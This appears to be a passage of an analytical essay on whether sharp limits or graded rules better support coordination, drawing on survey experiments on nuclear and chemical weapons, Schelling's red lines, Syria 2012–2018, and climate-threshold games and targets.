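People may also misreport their views. *The two faces of opposition to chemical weapons* (Blair, Chu and Schwartz, 2022) used list experiments, which let respondents reveal an unpopular opinion without admitting to it. People report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, and one group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement. If that group agrees with 2.3 statements on average and the other group with 2.0, for example, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive one. If only 15% agree with it when asked directly, about another 15% are hiding their view.

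With this method, the researchers estimated that 10% to 17% of respondents hid their support for chemical weapons. Direct questions therefore overstate how many people sincerely object to these weapons. But people would have little reason to hide their support unless they expected disapproval, and that expectation keeps a convention going. The convention could weaken if it became common knowledge that many of its apparent supporters were pretending.

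### Judging a number alone or beside another

The studies conflict less than they appear to. In the story about executions and in Sagan and Valentino's survey, each group judged a different amount of harm, and the amount had little effect on their judgments. In the conjoint experiment, each person compared many strikes, and the number of casualties mattered a good deal. Respondents could also tell from the words "some" and "a massive amount" which death tolls were low and which were high.

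Slovic and colleagues tested the effect of comparison directly. After respondents had considered one nuclear strike, the researchers let them choose among two nuclear strikes and the ground war. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill two million people, support for that strike dropped from 27.6% to 5.1%, and about 35% chose the strike that would kill 100,000.

People can therefore respond strongly to amounts when they see two of them together. This makes the flat responses to executions weaker evidence of a deep habit of judging by kind. If participants had seen one execution and ten executions side by side, they would probably have called ten worse. It is less clear whether they would also have wanted a heavier penalty.

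Comparing amounts also made some people more willing to use a nuclear weapon at all. In the group that had started with the larger strike, support for nuclear use rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. One respondent who switched to the smaller strike said "it's kind of like a bargain". Part of the rise may come from people who were always willing to kill 100,000 civilians but not two million. That cannot explain all of it, because only 32.2% of the group that had started with the smaller strike chose nuclear use when they faced the same three options.

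A planner who shows a president a large nuclear strike first may make a small one seem moderate. This is a risk for anyone who wants to keep the nuclear line while grading weapons by how much harm they do. It also gives some experimental support to Goddard and Larkin's worry that precise, low-yield weapons could become acceptable on humanitarian grounds, although the "smaller" strike in the experiment would still have killed 100,000 people.

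The scenarios partly explain why so many people accepted nuclear use to save soldiers, but comparison does not. In the Iran surveys, refusing to use nuclear weapons could lead to thousands of American deaths, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the conjoint experiment, respondents could often choose a non-nuclear strike, the enemy was nuclear-armed, and the strike did not directly save any American troops. In that experiment, 76% chose the alternative when it had a 65% chance of success and the nuclear option had a 95% chance.

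Many respondents seem to treat the nuclear line as important but would accept crossing it for a large enough benefit. This fits Paul's description of a tradition better than it fits the idea of a strict taboo. It is also compatible with a convention, which can last as long as governments rarely gain enough from breaking it. But it suggests that public revulsion would be a weak safeguard against nuclear use in a war that was going badly.

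### From voters to governments

Opinion surveys are most informative about whether voters would restrain their own leaders. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians changed their foreign policy views after seeing public opinion data, and others in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. A president who expected most voters to approve of a strike would have less reason to fear a backlash at home.

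Survey answers about an imaginary war may not predict how people would react to a real one. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise surveys whose fictitious scenarios leave out political stakes and context. Before the 2016 presidential election, they instead ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. In a real crisis, voters would also hear party leaders, generals and allied governments argue about what to do.

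A larger limitation of all these studies as tests of the theory is that respondents answer alone and lose nothing if other people answer differently. Government leaders have to predict what other governments will do, so they might privately think a small nuclear strike was justified and still punish it because they expected their allies to.

A closer test would pay pairs of people to punish together and make punishing alone costly. Some pairs would get slightly unreliable reports of how much harm an offender had done, and others would get equally unreliable reports of whether the offender had committed a certain kind of act. If Hoffman and colleagues are right, pairs with yes-or-no reports should keep punishing according to those reports, while pairs told the amount of harm should gradually abandon any threshold they started with. None of the experiments described here ran this test.

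Some surveys ask about nuclear use by other countries, which matters because the convention relies on outsiders to object. Schwartz (2024) quotes a Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, while a larger share of people in other countries would doubt that it was just. Survey experiments in the United States and India, described in an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, found a different pattern. Respondents were no less supportive when an allied or partner country used nuclear weapons than when their own did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by a foreign country.

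A government that used a nuclear weapon might therefore face less public anger in friendly countries than the convention's defenders hope. The governments of those countries could still punish it to protect the precedent, and their voters might judge a rival's nuclear strike more harshly than an ally's. The targets in these scenarios also had no nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to fear that the war would spread.

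## Red lines: threats tied to a sharp limit

An actor draws a red line by declaring a limit and threatening to respond if another actor crosses it. A red line has four parts: the limit, an audience that might cross it, a response, and a reason for the audience to believe the response will come. The nuclear taboo, by contrast, restrains governments even though nobody has published a penalty for breaking it.

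The threat is weaker if any part is missing. In March 2024 Joe Biden declared a red line against an Israeli invasion of Rafah, a city in southern Gaza. A New York Times correspondent, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Red Lines*, noted that Biden never said what would happen if Benjamin Netanyahu ignored him.

A focal point requires even less than a taboo, because two armies can stop at the same river without either announcing anything. The same limit can also play several roles. "No gas" was a focal point in the Second World War, and an American president later attached a threat to it. Campaigners also call for "red lines" for AI, by which they often mean prohibitions they want governments to adopt.

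### How a public limit binds the government that declares it

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compares defending California with defending France. The United States did not need to say it would fight for California, because nobody doubted it. Some French people did doubt that it would fight for France, and a promise alone could not reassure them, so the United States had to commit itself more strongly.

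The United States did this in West Berlin by stationing about 7,000 soldiers there. They could not have held off the Soviet army, but a Soviet attack would have killed many of them, and no president could easily have ignored those deaths. Strategists call such a force a tripwire.

A government can also stake its reputation on a threat. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, now usually called Taiwan. Schelling thought the resolution was aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc, and that it created an obligation as well as announcing one. After committing itself so publicly, the United States could not abandon the island without losing prestige everywhere.

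Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value by defending an island and 6 by giving it up. It would give the island up. But if it has publicly promised to fight, breaking the promise would lose it another 5, because rivals would stop believing its other threats. Retreat would then mean a total loss of 11, so the government would now prefer to fight.

A retreat is easiest to see at a sharp limit. Schelling wrote that if the United States gave up California, it could not persuade anyone that it would make a stand at the Mississippi. He thought honour and outrage "are not meant to be matters of degree". He also warned that promises lose value if a government makes too many, so Congress could not pass a resolution for every small territory it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone.

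Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat, doubts that states have fixed limits. He thinks Russia has no red lines, only a range of options whose risks and benefits it keeps reassessing. In 2022 Vladimir Putin declared the Ukrainian city of Kherson part of Russia and made nuclear threats, but Ukrainian forces retook the city six weeks later and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Schelling's view is closer to this than it sounds, since he called a commitment less a policy than a prediction of what a government would do. Leaders still weigh their options after drawing a red line, although the line changes the consequences they have to consider. Political scientists disagree about how much backing down once affects whether others believe a state's next threat.

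### What a sharp limit permits

"One more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if he believes stopping will keep him safe. As Schelling points out, every threat of this kind therefore also needs an assurance. An opponent also learns from the assurance how far it can go. Lebovic (2016), writing about nuclear arms control, calls these permissions "green lights".

An opponent can go right up to the limit, or it can cross in steps that each seem too small to punish. Schelling illustrates the second method, known as salami tactics, with a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and then he starts to wade. Soon he is swimming, and his parents are telling him not to go out of sight.

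Governments do this by sending a patrol over a border and calling it a mistake if anyone objects. If nobody objects, they send a larger one. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes the method as repeated, limited faits accomplis and lists five conditions that make it attractive:

- retaliation would be costly for the victim
- the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain
- the gain is easy to seize
- the aggressor can calm fears that it will take more
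- there is more to take

A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes without permission, hoping the other will accept it rather than fight. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Dan Altman (2018) gives the example of a robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber could shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. A fait accompli would be to grab the wallet, betting that the man won't attack him to get it back.

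States that gain territory mostly seize it rather than obtain it through threats. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. In the same period, states gave up territory in response to only thirteen public threats, according to a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy but suffered only one casualty, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

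States often grab places where the limit was unclear. In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. Islands seem especially vulnerable. In a 2018 presentation, Altman counted 36 island grabs since 1918, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to war. In the previous century, no third country had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab.

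This gives some support to the idea that sharp limits deter better than vague ones. But the two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the territory that states wanted was in a gray area. The data also leave out any grab that a state considered and abandoned because the limit was clear.

Schelling's explanation of salami tactics supports sharp categories more directly. He thought the tactics worked best where offences lay on a smooth scale, with "no sharp qualitative division" between minor and major ones. If a rule allows a little gas, an army can use slightly more each week, whereas under a total ban the first gas shell is a breach. But "in the water" also sounds like a sharp category, and the child in Schelling's example still found gaps in it. Schelling thought that most commitments are ambiguous in their details, and that even at a firm border some trespasses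 are too minor for anyone to go to war over.

Altman doubts that clearer declarations are enough to solve the problem and often prefers tripwires, with West Berlin as the precedent. But deploying troops to a disputed island as a tripwire can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

### Leaving the limit vague

A defender can also stop an opponent from going right up to the line by hiding where the line is. Imagine an invader that values each kilometre of land at 1 point. In a war, it would lose 10 points and any land it had taken. If the defender announces that it will fight at 10 kilometres and the invader believes it, the invader will advance almost that far.

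Now suppose the defender says only that it will fight at some point, and the invader thinks every point from 0 to 20 kilometres is equally likely. Advancing *x* kilometres brings war with probability *x*/20, so the invader's expected payoff is

*x*(1 − *x*/20) − 10(*x*/20).

This is highest at 5 kilometres. Hiding the line halves the land the invader takes, but creates a one-in-four chance of a war that a clear line would have prevented.

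Schelling thought this kind of uncertainty could be useful, because a state that cannot defend every detail of its commitments might still discourage small violations if it has a reputation for sometimes overreacting. He compared this to "an occasional booby trap placed at random". Vagueness also gives a government more freedom. Eisenhower and Dulles said the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it seemed to be part of an assault on Formosa. They could then avoid fighting for a small island without openly breaking a promise.

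The calculation above assumes that the defender has chosen a line in secret and will keep to it. But Schelling had already warned that a government with vague limits may prefer to conclude that nobody has crossed them. When East Germany built a wall through Berlin in 1961, the Western powers were clearly committed to their own sectors, but their commitment to the whole city was ambiguous. They interpreted it in a way that did not require them to knock the wall down. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

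A government can also be clear about the limit and vague about the response. This was roughly the case in West Berlin, where both sides knew where the Western sectors ended but could not be sure what would follow an attack. Schelling thought the danger that events would get out of hand was part of the threat.

The same combination failed in Pakistan. In 1984 the Reagan administration wanted Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, to keep uranium enrichment below 5%, which is enough for reactor fuel but not for weapons. Documents collected in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) show that officials called this limit a red line but disagreed about whether to name the penalty for crossing it. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid. In his letter to Zia, Reagan said only that higher enrichment would have "the same implications"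 as other nuclear activities they had already discussed.

A later American memo, held by the National Security Archive, records that Zia pledged to stay below 5% and broke the pledge. In June 1986 Adelman warned that without real pressure Zia would go on believing "that he can lie to us with impunity", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. But the United States was sending aid through Pakistan to fighters in Afghanistan, and Burr reports that Reagan and his top advisers did not want to jeopardise this. They had a precise limit and evidence that Zia had breached it. An explicit penalty might have made it harder for them to do nothing, but it would not have made Pakistan's help less valuable.

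### Syria, 2012 to 2018

By August 2012 the war in Syria had killed as many as 18,000 people, according to the UN figure in Atlanta Black Star's *Obama Warns Syria That Using Chemical Weapons Crosses ‘Red Line’* (2012). On 20 August, in remarks excerpted by the Atlantic Council, Barack Obama told reporters that he had not ordered military action, but that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be a red line for the United States. That, he added, "would change my calculus".

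This red line was less sharp than people tend to remember. "A whole bunch" implies a large amount, so a single shell might not have counted, and the president could still have decided to do nothing after changing his calculus.

In April 2013 the White House told senators that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The United States did not strike. Bashar al-Assad may have been testing the limit in the way Schelling described, or his commanders may have used small amounts of gas because it served a local purpose.

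On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed at least 734 people according to *Norms and Norm Contestation* (Orchard and Wiener, 2023), and 1,429 according to the American government. The disagreement made little difference, because on either count someone had used gas on a large scale. If the red line had been a thousand deaths, whether Assad had crossed it would have depended on which figure was used.

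The response still did not come. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted against military action. A day later the American government said it had "high confidence" that Assad's forces were responsible. Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. Officials gave classified briefings to about 185 members, according to a White House transcript published by the American Presidency Project. But support was weak, and the crisis ended without a congressional vote authorising force.

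Obama also tried to present the threat as more than his own. On 4 September he said that the world, not he, had set the red line, a remark examined in *I didn’t set a red line. The world set a red line*. He was appealing to the international ban on chemical weapons, although Syria had not yet joined the treaty.

Later that month Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council endorsed it. Syria joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of these left the country in June 2014, and contractors finished destroying them in January 2016.

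Syria had not given up everything, and the attacks continued. Some used sarin. Others used chlorine, which Syria could legally keep because of its many industrial applications, but not use as a weapon. The table shows the attacks that led to the main confrontations. The third column compares each death toll with the war's average of 83 civilian deaths a day, based on the UN estimate for its first ten years.

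| Attack | Minimum deaths | Equivalent in average days of war | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | 734 | 9 days | Threat of strikes, then the removal agreement |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | 80 | 1 day | American missile strike on one air base |
| Douma, April 2018 | 40 | Half a day | American, British and French strikes |

Together these attacks killed at least 854 people, or about 0.3% of the 306,887 civilians in the UN estimate. With the American figure for Ghouta, the share is 0.5%. Smaller gas attacks would add to the total, but conventional weapons killed most of the war's victims.

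### Whether the line failed

Many American politicians thought it had. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, Donald Trump said in a White House statement that Obama had set a red line "and then did nothing". In his March 2026 column *Trump's red lines mean nothing now*, Zakaria recalls that Marco Rubio spoke of "generational and reputational damage". On this reading, Assad called Obama's bluff. Critics can add that Assad kept some of his chemical weapons and went on using them, and that by limiting the threat to gas, Obama suggested Assad could kill people by other means.

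On the more favourable reading, the threat worked without Obama having to carry it out. Assad gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which air strikes could not have destroyed as safely or as thoroughly. He did so while an American strike was still possible, and his Russian allies had good reason to prevent one. Orchard and Wiener also cite Richard Price's observation that nobody in the Security Council debates tried to justify the attack as an exception to the ban.

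Both readings are partly right, because the aim of the threat changed. Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which tries to make someone act. Obama's threat failed to deter the attack on Ghouta, then helped compel Syria to partially disarm. Schelling warned that compellence is harder to define, since "do nothing" is simple but "go back" leaves open how far. In Syria, inspectors could count the chemicals that Assad declared but could not be sure how much he had hidden.

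The later strikes also had mixed results. Orchard and Wiener report that chemical attacks did not decline after the American strike in 2017. The attacks paused after the larger joint strikes in 2018, and the United States did not allege another until September 2019. But Assad's forces also captured Douma in April 2018, so they had less reason to use gas around the capital.

Premise 3 of the argument from coordination is that actors can commit themselves to a sharp line and that breaches of it are visible. Syria supports the claim about visibility for large attacks. People around the world knew about the Ghouta attack within hours, and governments soon had strong evidence of who was responsible. Small attacks, especially with chlorine, were easier to deny.

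Obama's statement made inaction more damaging for him, as the criticism shows, but not damaging enough to outweigh the prospect of striking without Britain or Congress. The sharp line did not bind him to act, much as the 5% limit did not bind Reagan. In both cases, the drawbacks of enforcing the limit seem to have mattered more than its clarity.

The red line did more to push Obama towards strikes on Syria than the roughly 100,000 earlier deaths that his critics pointed to. Tens of thousands of those deaths came in the year between his statement and the attack on Ghouta, and he did not threaten strikes over them. This comparison supports the case for sharp categories, but it is not a clean test, because he had never declared a limit on total deaths and the ban on chemical weapons was already decades old.

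Trump's first strike on Syria suggests that the older ban on chemical weapons mattered independently of Obama's promise. Trump had not declared a red line of his own before the gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, although he may have wanted to look tougher than Obama. He responded with force even though the gas killed about as many people as died in the war on an average day.

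## What it costs to draw a line in an arbitrary place

The ban on chemical weapons follows a difference in kind, but many limits are numbers that somebody had to choose. How arbitrary a number is depends on whether anything changes at that point. A reservoir spills over its dam when the water passes the top, and engineers know that height. A fish stock may collapse if it falls below some level, but nobody knows the level. Nothing special happens to a car at 50 kilometres an hour, the speed limit officials picked for many European cities.

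A village below a dam floods if the water rises too far, whether or not anyone enforces a rule. Drivers who slightly exceed a speed limit of 50 usually face only the consequences that other people impose.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people cooperate better when they know where a natural threshold lies. In Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

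The cheap chips represented ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones removing carbon dioxide from the air, though nobody told the students this. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

If the other nine students each buy 15 chips, the tenth can bring the total to 150 by spending €6, which saves her €15. If the others buy none, she cannot reach 150 alone, so her best choice is also to buy none. This is a coordination game, and 15 chips each is the obvious focal point. Eight of the ten groups reached 150. The other two failed because one member of each bought far fewer chips than promised.

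In another version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded. But when the loss was fixed at €15 and the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth reduced its risk only to 93%. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, only three of the ten groups reduced their risk at all, and none reduced it below 80%.

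The collapse happens because an extra €1 chip is worth less to its buyer than its price. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the usual return. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. All ten would do best if everyone bought 20 chips, but each gains by leaving the expensive ones to others, which makes this a prisoners' dilemma.

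### How much uncertainty is too much

A narrower range makes each chip more likely to be decisive. An expensive chip pays for itself if 15 divided by the width of the range, plus 0.05, is more than 1, so the range has to be narrower than about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students.

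| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss, so a small increase in uncertainty was enough to end cooperation.

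In a related paper, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) added a version with no threshold, in which each chip brought only its small return. Groups bought an average of 49 chips in this version, 77 with an uncertain threshold and 151 with a known one. So even with an uncertain threshold, groups made more effort than when harm changed gradually. But students facing a threshold also had €15 more to lose, which may explain the extra effort.

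The three papers report identical results for the known threshold and for the widest range, so they probably share those groups, which makes newer experiments more valuable. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Australia play a longer game in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left.

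Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132. Nine out of ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120, the middle of every range. Among the uncertain groups, three out of ten did so without a warning, four after a warning with the wider range and seven after one with the narrower range.

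Only groups with a known threshold did significantly better on this measure than groups with an uncertain one, though the narrow warning significantly raised contributions in the second half. Seven out of ten also overstates how safe those groups were, because only two of the ten reached the $132 that guaranteed protection.

*On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) describes experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it and take too much.

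These games are also relevant to chosen lines, because students who did not know the threshold could still agree on a target. In the 2012 study, their proposals averaged 166 chips and were visible to everyone in the group, but the groups then bought only 77. The public target had little effect when each player gained by falling short of it.

### How two degrees became the limit

The 2-degree limit that climate negotiators adopted was largely a choice, although they had wanted one that marked a real danger in nature. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the limit to the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees Celsius would take global temperatures outside their range over the last several hundred thousand years. He called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 he had forgotten suggesting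 the number.

In 1990 an international advisory group justified 2°C differently, warning that the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly beyond it. Five years later, a German government council returned to the historical range. It estimated that global temperatures had peaked at 16.1°C in the last warm period between ice ages, and added half a degree of tolerance to set a limit of 16.6°C. The world was then at 15.3°C, so the limit allowed 1.3 degrees of further warming. With the 0.7 degrees that had already occurred, the total was 2 degrees. If the council had chosen a tolerance of one degree, the total would have been 2.5.

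The European Union adopted a 2°C limit on warming in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below it. Jaeger and Jaeger observe that politicians treated the number as a scientific result while scientists treated it as a political one. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues write in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that the public also believes scientists identified 2°C as a safe limit.

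Jaeger and Jaeger found no argument that singled out 2°C. Simulations suggested that an important system of Atlantic currents would survive warming of up to 2.5°C, while concerns about sea level supported a limit below 2°C. Nordhaus later compared the costs and benefits of climate policy and preferred about 3.5°C, but the same method could produce a limit of 2°C under different assumptions.

### The target as a focal point

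Jaeger and Jaeger nevertheless defend 2°C as a focal point. They compare it to a speed limit of 50, which could have been 47 or 53 if those numbers were as easy to settle on. They think 2°C is a better focal point than 1.5°C, and that the chance of exceeding it doesn't count against it any more than speeding counts against a speed limit. After several decades of serious effort, governments could revise the number based on what they had learned.

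But a speed limit sets how fast each driver may go, and the police can fine drivers individually, whereas a temperature limit doesn't specify how much each country should cut its emissions. Jaeger and Jaeger acknowledge this difference but think a shared target can still motivate and organise many separate efforts.

Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest a more serious problem. A focal point helps people choose between several stable outcomes. In their game with a wide range of possible thresholds, the only stable outcome was for nobody to buy anything, so no target could have been stable. Jaeger and Jaeger are more hopeful, because they think some countries can cut emissions without harming their economies, even if their competitors don't cut theirs. But those countries would need less assurance that others will follow, and so would have less need for a focal point.

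In 2014 the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel urged governments to abandon the 2°C target. National Geographic quotes them conceding that it had offered "a simple focal point". UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’* reports their objections that governments would probably miss the target, that it let politicians pretend to be acting, and that it had let governments neglect adaptation. Kennel also said that diplomats negotiating a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to".

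Victor and Kennel wanted governments to track several "vital signs" instead, such as ocean heat and greenhouse gas concentrations. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of “Ditch the 2°C warming goal!”* rejected their claims that the target was out of reach and that nobody could translate it into emission limits. The research institute IIASA (2015) reports that Rogelj and colleagues compared several measures and concluded that temperature was the best single one.

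Using several indicators would give a fuller picture of the climate, but would make it harder to settle on one line. A government could cite whichever indicator made its record look best.

### From 2°C to 1.5°C, and past it

A year after Copenhagen, negotiators in Cancún were already discussing a limit of 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed countries to stay well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to stop at 1.5°C. The lower limit would prevent more harm, but it gave governments a second conspicuous number that they were likely to exceed sooner.

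According to the EU's climate monitoring service, global warming averaged more than 1.5°C in 2024 and is virtually certain to do so again in 2026 (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). The service also expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to be above 1.5°C. Even that would not formally breach the limit, which applies to averages over decades.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October 2026 that a breach of 1.5 degrees was "imminent and unavoidable". UNEP's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), introduces a new benchmark in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 degrees and returns to 1.5 by 2100. Meeting it would require countries to cut emissions by 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but their current pledges amount to only 11–15%.

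It is hard to tell how missing the 1.5°C target has affected efforts to limit warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. The slowdown followed the Paris Agreement, but solar and wind power also spread faster than forecasters had expected. According to EconoTimes' *UNEP Says the World Can No Longer Avoid a 1.5°C Warming Overshoot* (2026), projections of future warming under current policies have fallen since 2015, but progress stalled after 2021. The stall began before the first full year above 1.5°C, so that year cannot have caused it, though governments may already have expected to miss the target.

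Governments have not openly given up on 1.5°C either. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, a draft decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), repeated their resolve to pursue that limit while expressing concern that warming would exceed it. They failed to adopt it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, published by an advocacy group, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) mainly blame the European Union's demand for a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They describe a dispute over that wording rather than over the temperature limit.

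### Four costs of a chosen line

One drawback of drawing a line is that people neglect harm below it. A rule to act at 2 degrees of warming gives nobody a reason to prefer 1.7 degrees to 1.9, although the extra warming does damage. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels add about 0.1 degrees to peak warming. That increase does harm whether the peak is above or below 2 degrees.

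People also tend to do just enough to stay on the right side of a line. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a threshold of 150 chips, groups bought 151 on average. They were right to stop there, because another expensive chip would have cost €1 and returned only €0.50 to the whole group. If the threshold had been arbitrary, buying more chips might have been worthwhile, but a target of 150 would have given them no reason to do so. The same incentive leads states to take steps just short of a rival's red line.

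Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game. Contributions rose towards the middle, dropped sharply and then rose again. The intermediate target still made groups modestly more likely to reach the final one, so a line can do more good than harm overall even if it encourages people to pause.

Actors who set their own targets can avoid effort altogether. Rogelj (2026), writing about UNEP's findings, noted that countries on track to meet their climate pledges had typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway.

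A line also becomes outdated, because the reasons for it change while the number stays the same. In the 1970s Nordhaus thought a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause roughly 2 degrees of warming. Later studies found that a doubling would probably cause considerably more, so a government could no longer treat the two limits as equivalent. Pielke argues in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* that the target has lost its original scientific justification.

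Updating a line has a drawback too. UNEP's new benchmark assumes that strong action starts in 2025, whereas the old one assumed a 2020 start. Countries' pledges for 2035 fall short of the new benchmark by the equivalent of 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but would have fallen short of the old one by 25 billion. The gap looks more than a third smaller with the same pledges. UNEP had good reason to drop a path that was no longer possible, but governments may learn that a target they miss for long enough will be replaced with an easier one.

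Finally, a line may stop guiding people once they have crossed it. In the game with a known threshold, each chip is worth only €0.05 to its buyer once the group can no longer reach 150. If voters believe that 1.5°C separates safety from catastrophe, they may likewise see little point in preventing more warming once it passes that level. UNEP tries to counter this by stressing that "exceedance does not mark a single uniform state of risk".

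That statement is accurate, but it makes the line less useful. A government that promises to return below the limit by 2100 is harder to hold to account than one that promised never to exceed it. Returning would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP says it is uncertain whether countries can do that.

### A constructed example

A simple example with invented numbers can show how these costs compare with the benefits of coordination. Suppose offenders cause harm *h*, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Several governments can undo the harm by acting together, at a total cost of 40. Joint action is therefore worth *h* − 40, so the governments should act whenever *h* is above 40.

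If they followed a perfect graded rule, they would act in 60% of cases and gain an average of 30 each time they acted, or 18 per case including those in which they do nothing. If they acted only above a line at 60, they would act in 40% of cases and gain an average of 40 each time, or 16 per case. With a line at 80, they would act in 20% of cases and gain an average of 50 each time, or 10 per case.

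In general, a line at *L* yields

18 − (*L* − 40)²/200.

A small error in placing the line therefore causes little loss, but the loss grows with the square of the error. It is 0.5 for a line at 50 and 8 for a line at 80.

Suppose the graded rule produces joint action in only a fraction *f* of the cases where it should, perhaps because each government doubts that the others will act. If failures are worth zero, the rule yields 18*f* per case. The table shows when a line that always works would do better.

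| Rule | Gain per case | Better than the graded rule if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 50 | 17.5 | 0.97 |
| Line at 60 | 16 | 0.89 |
| Line at 80 | 10 | 0.56 |
| A kind of act found in 20% of cases, unrelated to harm | 2 | 0.11 |

The last row represents a category unrelated to the amount of harm. The average harm in those cases is 50, so acting gains an average of 10 in a fifth of cases. Governments would do better with this category only if the graded rule almost never worked. A ban on a kind of weapon may therefore need to track harm fairly well, unless it also deters many attacks, an effect the example leaves out.

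The line may also work less well than it does in the table. If a line at 60 produces joint action only 80% of the time, it yields 12.8, and the graded rule does better whenever *f* is above 0.71. Offenders may also adjust to the line. If everyone who would have caused between 40 and 60 units of harm goes right up to 60, the line allows an extra 2 units of harm per case. Its value then falls from 16 to 14, and it does better than the graded rule only if *f* is below 0.78.

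Failed attempts at joint action could have the opposite effect. Suppose the governments lose 10 each time joint action fails under the graded rule, because some of them act alone. A line at 60 that always works would then be better than the graded rule whenever *f* is below 0.92, and a line at 80 whenever *f* is below 0.67.

### When the benefits exceed the costs

Premise 4 of the argument for sharp categories is that actors gain more from coordinating on a line than they lose from its imperfect placement. The example suggests this is often true when the line is only moderately misplaced and actors cannot coordinate without it. Hoffman and colleagues' theorem applies to such a case, in which states rely on private estimates and none will punish alone. In that case, *f* could be close to zero, and even a line at 80 would be a large improvement.

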